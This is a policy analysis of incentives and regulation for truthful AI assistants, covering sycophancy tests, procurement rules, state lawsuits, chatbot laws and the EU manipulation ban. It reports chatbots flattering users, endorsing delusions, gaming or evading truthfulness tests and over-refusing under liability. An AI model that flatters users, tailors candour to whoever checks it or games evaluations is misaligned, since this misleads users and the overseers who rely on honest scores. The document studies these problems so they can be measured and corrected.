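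SpaceX also earns money by renting computers to Anthropic, one of Grok's competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to the Colossus clusters, which xAI built to train and run Grok, according to Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. SpaceX would need more than 60 million subscribers at $20 a month to bring in as much. It might have kept the clusters for Grok if enough customers had wanted it, or it might have rented them out anyway because Anthropic offered so much.

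Independent tests of Grok's accuracy have given mixed results. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the sources. Grok 3, which then cost $40 a month, was wrong 94% of the time, the worst result of the eight. In November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a test of factual knowledge. Grok 4 got more questions right than any other model, but came third on the main score, which penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. Both tests used old versions, so they are weak evidence of Grok's accuracy today. Grok's makers advertised it as truth-seeking at the time of both tests, despite the different results.

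Knowing a lot of facts also doesn't make an assistant impartial. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on divisive subjects, and xAI changed Grok's instructions. A customer who shared Musk's views might have found those answers honest. The label "truth-seeking" can appeal both to people who want accuracy and to people who think other assistants are biased against their side, much as Ground News's advertising can. Researchers could separate the two groups by offering the same assistant under different descriptions, seeing who signed up, and checking whether those customers stayed when it contradicted them.

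### Where competition leads

Optimists expect competition to reward accuracy even if most people never check an answer. Large customers run their own tests, researchers publish benchmarks, and news of embarrassing failures spreads quickly. The shift in growth from Anthropic to OpenAI in the third quarter fits this view, as does the comparison of 54 models, which found no clear rise in sycophancy. Companies also try to win trust by criticising each other, as Anthropic did when it built its first Super Bowl campaign around OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

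Careful buyers can protect careless ones as long as everyone gets the same product. If one customer in ten checks answers and leaves after finding a serious error, a company that sells a single version has to satisfy that customer. But an AI assistant can treat users differently. If it remembers which users ask for sources and object to praise, it can be candid with them and agreeable with everyone else, so the careful users no longer protect the others. This could happen without anyone planning it, if a company trains its model to please each user.

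Pessimists expect people to choose AI assistants that share their views. In one speculative fiction scenario set in 2028, Donald Trump's supporters, the far left and people in the middle each have their own AI system. Hedge funds and a few academics use a more accurate system, which is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Consultancies sell managers a confident version with attractive graphics, which helps the managers avoid blame. Tests show which system is most accurate, but few people care, and the partisan assistants become good at persuading their users to distrust it.

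In the scenario, the accurate system at first wins money by betting against the others. Its advantage shrinks over time, and the systems compete for uncommitted people, who are easier to win over than believers. Eventually most people rely permanently on one system. They let it manage their money and negotiate with other groups' systems, so they stay with it even when it makes errors.

Parts of this story are plausible. Investors already buy forecasts that most people would never pay for, and the story's managers resemble those who, in Hanson's view, want excuses more than forecasts. AI companies have been cutting prices, which gives them the same motive to differentiate themselves as the newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. Giving an existing model a political slant is also much cheaper than training a new one.

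However, people are not yet sorting themselves in this way. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026 and 27.4% will use Gemini. Both are for a general audience, and a business that sells to everyone has good reason not to offend half of its customers. Emarketer forecasts only 5.4% for Claude, so attacking a rival's advertisements has not made it a mass product.

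Sorting could instead happen inside a single assistant that adapts to each user. Market shares would not show it, because no one would have to switch brands. Researchers could look for it by asking the same factual questions from accounts with different political histories. It would be worrying if the answers differed on facts, such as whether a vaccine works, but not if they differed only in tone and examples.

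Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of questions. Competition should improve answers where customers soon learn whether an answer was right, as they do with code. An assistant that confirms people's beliefs can keep a reputation for accuracy indefinitely on questions about politics or personal life, where the truth may never become clear.

### Tests and funding for truthful assistants

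In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes strengthening the incentive to be accurate through public tests and regular rankings written for journalists. The tests would measure "epistemic virtue", which covers calibration, clarity and resistance to sycophancy and bias. One method is to ask the same question twice and reverse which answer would flatter the user. If an assistant gives a business plan 8 out of 10 when told it is the user's and 6 when told it is a rival's, the two-point gap measures its sycophancy. Swapping the names of companies in a dispute can show whether an assistant favours its maker.

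Forethought admits that most people will never look up the rankings, and NewsGuard's labels had little average effect even on people who did not have to look them up. Rankings are more likely to work through journalists, business buyers and AI companies' staff. Even a test score that no customer saw could have helped the OpenAI employees who had misgivings about the flattering ChatGPT update.

Companies might also train their models to pass the tests without becoming more truthful. For example, an assistant that gave every plan 5 out of 10 would show no favouritism, but its ratings would be useless. Forethought proposes varying the methods and measuring several qualities at once, so that an assistant can't do well just by refusing to commit.

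Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests a measure that is harder to game. Independent evaluators would have people discuss a subject with an assistant, then test whether they answered related questions better or worse than before. This measures what an accuracy tool is supposed to improve, but it is expensive. To reliably detect a rise in correct answers from 60% to 65%, researchers would need roughly 1,500 independent answers from people who used the assistant and another 1,500 from people who did not. They would have to repeat this for each subject and each new model.

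Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* urges AI companies, large charitable funders and governments to pay for developing better tools rather than for individual users' subscriptions. As AI takes over more of the research, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Forethought expects the difficulty to shift towards getting people to trust the right tools and checking quality on questions with no agreed answer.

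Outside funding makes economic sense when one check can serve many people. *Design Sketches* estimates that an AI-written note correcting a social media post might cost between 1 and 10 cents. No reader would pay 10 cents for it, but if 10,000 people see the note, the cost is a thousandth of a cent per person. Checking everything one person reads for misleading rhetoric would cost at least $1 an hour and perhaps far more, so a funder would do better to start with material that reaches a large audience.

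Grants can pay for a tool without making anyone want it. Clearer Thinking's calibration game is free, and so are nearly all fact-checks, yet most people don't seek them out. Funders can also change their minds, as Meta did. Forethought suggests building the tools into platforms people already use or aiming them at experts, so that most people can benefit without seeking them out, just as they benefit from weather satellites without looking at the data.

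A charity's tool could also be wrong. Forethought worries that a tool that wins trust early could keep that trust without deserving it, especially if it recommends itself and disparages its rivals. A funder's good intentions can't rule this out where nobody can check the answers, and they might make users less suspicious. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to be able to inspect how such tools work and measure how they behave.

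Few organisations have both the money to build an excellent assistant and incentives that match the public interest. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that poorer organisations with better incentives concentrate on publicly testing the assistants that richer ones build. This seems a better use of limited money than financing a rival to ChatGPT. If a $5 million testing programme made ChatGPT slightly more candid, the improvement would reach a billion people at a cost of half a cent each, whereas the developer of a new assistant would first have to persuade them to switch.

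## Laws and purchasing rules on truthful AI

Charities can pay for tests of AI assistants. Governments can require such tests, refuse to buy assistants that fail them, or sue companies whose products mislead people. Which of these would help depends on why the market supplies too little accuracy.

### Matching remedies to causes

In the earlier example, a buyer refused a tool that would have left them $20 a month better off, because they noticed only a fifth of the gain (d = 0.2) and would have paid $6 to avoid being corrected.

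If the main problem is that buyers can't see errors, measurement and disclosure may help. A trusted public score that raised d from 0.2 to 0.6 would make the same tool seem worth $12 − $6 = $6, so the buyer would start paying for it.

An accuracy score gives buyers no reason to pay for benefits that go to other people, such as those from better-informed voting. Someone has to pay for them on everyone's behalf, through a subsidy or public purchasing.

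Disclosure also fails when people mainly want comfort. If a buyer would pay $25 a month to avoid correction, the tool is worth −$5 to them even when they see its full benefit. That alone doesn't justify interfering, since an adult may reasonably decline an unpleasant service. The case for interfering is stronger if the comfort leads to harm the person doesn't foresee, as when a chatbot endorses a delusion, or if it harms someone else. The law then has to put a duty on the seller or change the default. People often leave settings alone, so someone who slightly prefers a flattering assistant may still keep a candid one if switching is a nuisance.

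A duty that applies to every seller also protects companies that want to be candid. If only one company adopted something like Naveed and Fain's unpopular objective assistant, it might lose customers to its rivals. That risk would be smaller if the rivals had to change too.

### The US government as a buyer

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order focuses mainly on diversity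 policies, and one of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

The Office of Management and Budget's guidance for implementing the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use rules, a technical summary of the model, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the hidden instructions the model receives, results of political bias tests, and scores for honesty and accuracy. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the system. The guidance sets no standard test or pass mark. It expires in December 2027 unless the Office renews it.

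Agencies have started to put this into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) passed on the requirements in a May letter about its own purchasing. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, went further in March with a draft contract clause that would have let the government test a vendor's system for truthfulness at any time without revealing how it tested, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A softer draft in June would give vendors written notice and time to fix a problem before losing the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal in August, when the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, submitted its comments.

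These rules target false statements and political slant, and deal with sycophancy only indirectly. A model that drops a correct answer because the user objects arguably breaks the first principle, since it is not being truthful. But an assistant that echoed left-wing views to one official and right-wing views to another might satisfy the neutrality principle, because each official would have prompted the political judgement they received.

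An agency could test for both problems by asking the model the same factual questions while posing as officials with different politics, and then arguing against its correct answers to see whether it changes them. The second test, with a pass mark of 80%, would have excluded the ordinary assistant in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

The government probably has limited influence as a customer. A $20-a-month subscription for two million federal employees would cost $480 million a year, or about 1% of OpenAI's revenue. A company is unlikely to redesign its main product for that amount. It might change only the version it sells to agencies, which wouldn't benefit the public.

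### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general raised the problem of sycophancy in a letter to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies (State Attorneys General, 2025; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering users, validating their doubts or urging them to act on impulse. They attributed it partly to training models on thumbs-up ratings.

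The letter also covers "delusional" outputs, which it defines as anything false or likely to mislead, including suggestions that the chatbot is human. This definition is broad enough to include a wrong date for a battle or a chatbot telling a user that it is in pain.

The attorneys general argued that companies may already be breaking laws against defective products and deceptive practices, and asked them to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026. They asked companies to test for sycophancy before each release and publish the results, let outside experts evaluate models and publish without needing approval, and recall a product if they can't stop dangerous outputs. They also asked companies to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue, and to judge managers on safety as well as growth.

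Several of these requests address what went wrong at OpenAI in April 2025. But the letter sets no threshold, so a company could publish a poor score and still comply. The letter is also not legally binding, so its force comes from the threat of a lawsuit.

Companies are asked to notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful sycophancy, which seems hard to carry out. Ordinary chatbots side with their users so often that a cautious company might notify nearly everyone, and people would soon ignore the messages.

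### Eight states sue OpenAI

At least four of the states that signed the letter were among the eight that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The eight are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common. Florida had filed a similar case in June.

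The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

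So the false statements at the centre of these cases are OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT, not ChatGPT's statements to users. The states also dispute the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". Florida's complaint cites a study in which chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers about world events, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

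This approach suits a credence good, because buyers who can't check quality have to rely on what the seller tells them. It also gives courts something definite to test, since they can compare OpenAI's advertising with its internal evaluations and with what its staff knew. But a company could comply by making more modest claims without changing the product. That is presumably why the eight states want court-ordered safeguards as well as financial penalties (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Florida wants its court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

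OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This position is self-interested, but it has some merit, because if a court forced only OpenAI to make its assistant more candid, people who wanted flattery could switch to another company's assistant.

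The company also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This is not very reassuring, because the states are worried about a minority of teenagers. If one teenager in a hundred used ChatGPT for five hours a day, that would add only three minutes to the average.

The suits are at an early stage, but such cases can lead to large settlements. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to resolve claims by nearly every state.

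### Companion chatbots in California and New York

Two states have laws on chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for detecting users who talk about suicide or self-harm and referring them to crisis services. Companies must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

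California's chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to disclose that the chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might think it was human. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

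Both laws are meant to protect vulnerable people, and officials can easily check compliance with many of their requirements. A tester can talk to the chatbot for three hours and see whether the reminder appears, or pose as a suicidal user and see whether it offers a helpline. Neither law requires the chatbot's answers to be true or prohibits it from agreeing too much.

The reminders may do little about flattery, because the advice in Cheng's experiments swayed people about equally whether or not they thought it came from AI. Many harmful conversations will also end before the three hours are up.

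California's legislators also considered rules that addressed the cause more directly. An earlier draft of the law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use through unpredictable rewards. A separate bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that it was broad enough to amount to a ban on children using such products. His concern is reasonable, because a developer can show that a model rarely validates false beliefs but would struggle to show that it never could.

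### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems outright. Since February 2025, companies have not been allowed to offer a system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these do all of the following:

- they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision;
- they lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
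- they cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 7% is about $3.5 billion.

The ban targets harm, so a false or flattering answer alone does not violate it. It is also unclear whether "purposefully" covers unplanned flattery that results from training on users' ratings, as happened at OpenAI.

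A regulator could test a suspect assistant by randomly giving people that assistant or a more neutral one and comparing their decisions. Experiments suggest that ordinary sycophancy would usually pass this test. The agreeable replies in Cheng's experiments made people less likely to apologise, but failing to apologise seldom does significant harm, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots did not entrench people's first choices. The cases of people who spent weeks with a chatbot that endorsed their delusions fit the ban much better. No ethical experiment could reproduce those cases, so a regulator would have to rely on records of real conversations.

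There is no good evidence yet that any of these American or European measures has made an assistant more truthful.

### Should governments decide what is true?

AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) argued that the American purchasing order encourages companies to censor their chatbots, and compared it with China's approach. The order's wording gives some grounds for this concern, because it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts whose inclusion distorts AI. Researchers study and dispute both, so a truthful assistant has to be able to describe the evidence, but a vendor worried about its contract might prefer to avoid the subject. Secret tests would make this worse, because the vendor could not tell which answers had put the contract at risk.

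A government can reduce the danger by choosing tests that don't require it to declare an official truth. For example, it can check whether an assistant gives a Democrat and a Republican the same account of a tax bill without deciding whether the bill is good. To test accuracy, it can ask only questions with settled answers, such as last year's unemployment rate. At least on political subjects, a government can therefore police an assistant's excessive agreement with users more easily than its false statements.

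In the United States, free-speech law could also block a general ban on false AI answers if courts treat a chatbot's output as speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the constitution protects even a man's lie about winning a military medal. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's words were protected. Governments have more freedom when they choose what to buy or punish misleading advertising, which helps to explain why American officials have relied on purchasing rules and consumer law.

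Penalties for false statements can also make assistants too cautious. Suppose a company gains 1 cent from each correct answer and expects to lose 9 cents in legal costs from each wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the company profits from giving it only when

p − 9(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 0.9. The assistant will refuse to give an answer that is 80% likely to be right, although someone with no better source would want it. Refusals can do harm too, and most of the harmful errors in the NOHARM test of medical assistants were omissions. A rule that punished wrong statements and ignored missing ones would push companies towards the more common kind of error.

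A better rule would require assistants to tell users how confident they are in an answer, for example 80%. The executive order's demand that models acknowledge uncertainty is sensible, but nobody has said how agencies should measure whether models do so.

### The accuracy paradox

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models*, object to treating accuracy as the main goal of regulation, though they don't oppose improving it. They argue that when a system becomes more accurate, or just sounds more authoritative, people stop checking it, so the remaining errors do more damage.

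Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much less people check. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong and v the share of wrong answers that users catch. The share of answers that mislead someone is then

e(1 − v).

Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time and users catch 60% of its errors, so 8% of its answers mislead them. If a new version is wrong only 10% of the time but users catch just 10% of its errors, 9% of its answers mislead them. If they catch 40%, the share falls to 6%. With these numbers, the new version misleads users more often than the old one only if they catch less than 20% of its errors.

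Li and colleagues argue for this drop conceptually but do not measure it. The evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Doctors told NBC that they mostly open OpenEvidence's sources only when an answer surprises them, which suggests that trust can replace checking. But people bidding for an AI drawing tool responded far too little to its demonstrated accuracy. If trust responds as weakly to accuracy, a real improvement will not make people much less careful. A more fluent or confident style could make them less careful even if accuracy does not improve.

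Their other main objection is better supported. An accuracy score can miss answers that mislead without stating anything false, such as those that select facts one-sidedly or give a false impression that experts agree. It can also miss sycophancy. A regulator who looked only at ordinary exam scores would have judged Naveed and Fain's four assistants equally good, although they differed greatly in how well they stood up to a user who was wrong.

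*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that European law relies too heavily on accuracy, while America's mix of consumer and sector-specific rules is more flexible but lacks coherent safeguards. European data-protection law, for example, requires personal data to be accurate. That helps a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered his children, but not someone whose assistant endorses a foolish plan without getting any fact wrong. The paper's proposals include having models express uncertainty and testing them on several qualities at once.

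### Publishing the scores

Governments could start with a lighter rule that requires companies to publish scores for sycophancy and calibration. People could still choose a flattering assistant. The rule would also raise fewer free speech problems than a ban on false answers, because American courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain factual information about a product. A score for political bias might not count as plain fact, but the rate at which a model abandons correct answers probably would.

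A score that measures only calibration is easy to game. An assistant that is right on 70% of questions and says "70% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. A second assistant says "90% sure" on half the questions and "50% sure" on the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half. It is also perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time overall, but it is much more useful. The Brier score distinguishes the two, at 0.21 for the first and 0.17 for the second (lower is better). A company should therefore have to publish both its calibration and its Brier score.

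Sycophancy tests have a similar loophole, because a model that never changes its answer will resist every wrong argument. Testers can close it by making the simulated user right half of the time. They would then subtract the percentage of wrong objections the model accepts from the percentage of correct ones it accepts. A model that never changes its answer would score 0 (0 − 0), as would one that always gives in (100 − 100). A model that accepts 90% of correct objections and 20% of wrong ones would score 70.

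Companies could also submit a version that differs from the one people use, or one that has no memory of past conversations. Testers should therefore use ordinary consumer accounts, including some with long chat histories, and repeat the test after each update. An annual test would have missed the version of ChatGPT that was available for only a few days in April 2025.

Frequent testing is affordable if it is automated. To reliably detect whether an update had raised the rate at which a model sides with its users from 60% to 63%, testers would need to ask each version about 4,000 questions. At one cent per question, testing both versions would cost $80.

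Deciding who should run the tests is harder. Companies know their models best but have a reason to choose measures that make them look good. A government laboratory has access and money, but a new administration might change the questions to suit its politics. If companies choose and pay private auditors, the auditors depend on those companies to hire them again. One workable arrangement would be to charge every company a fee, have an independent body choose the auditor, and publish the method but keep the current questions secret. Auditors could release old questions so that outsiders could check them for bias.

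Most people would probably ignore the results, and a few might use a sycophancy score to find the most agreeable assistant. Organisations are more likely to use the scores well because they can compare products before signing a contract.

Federal agencies could begin without a new law because the guidance already lets them ask vendors for honesty and accuracy scores. Each vendor can currently choose the test that suits it. If agencies all asked for the same few tests and published the results, hospitals, schools and companies could use those results for free.
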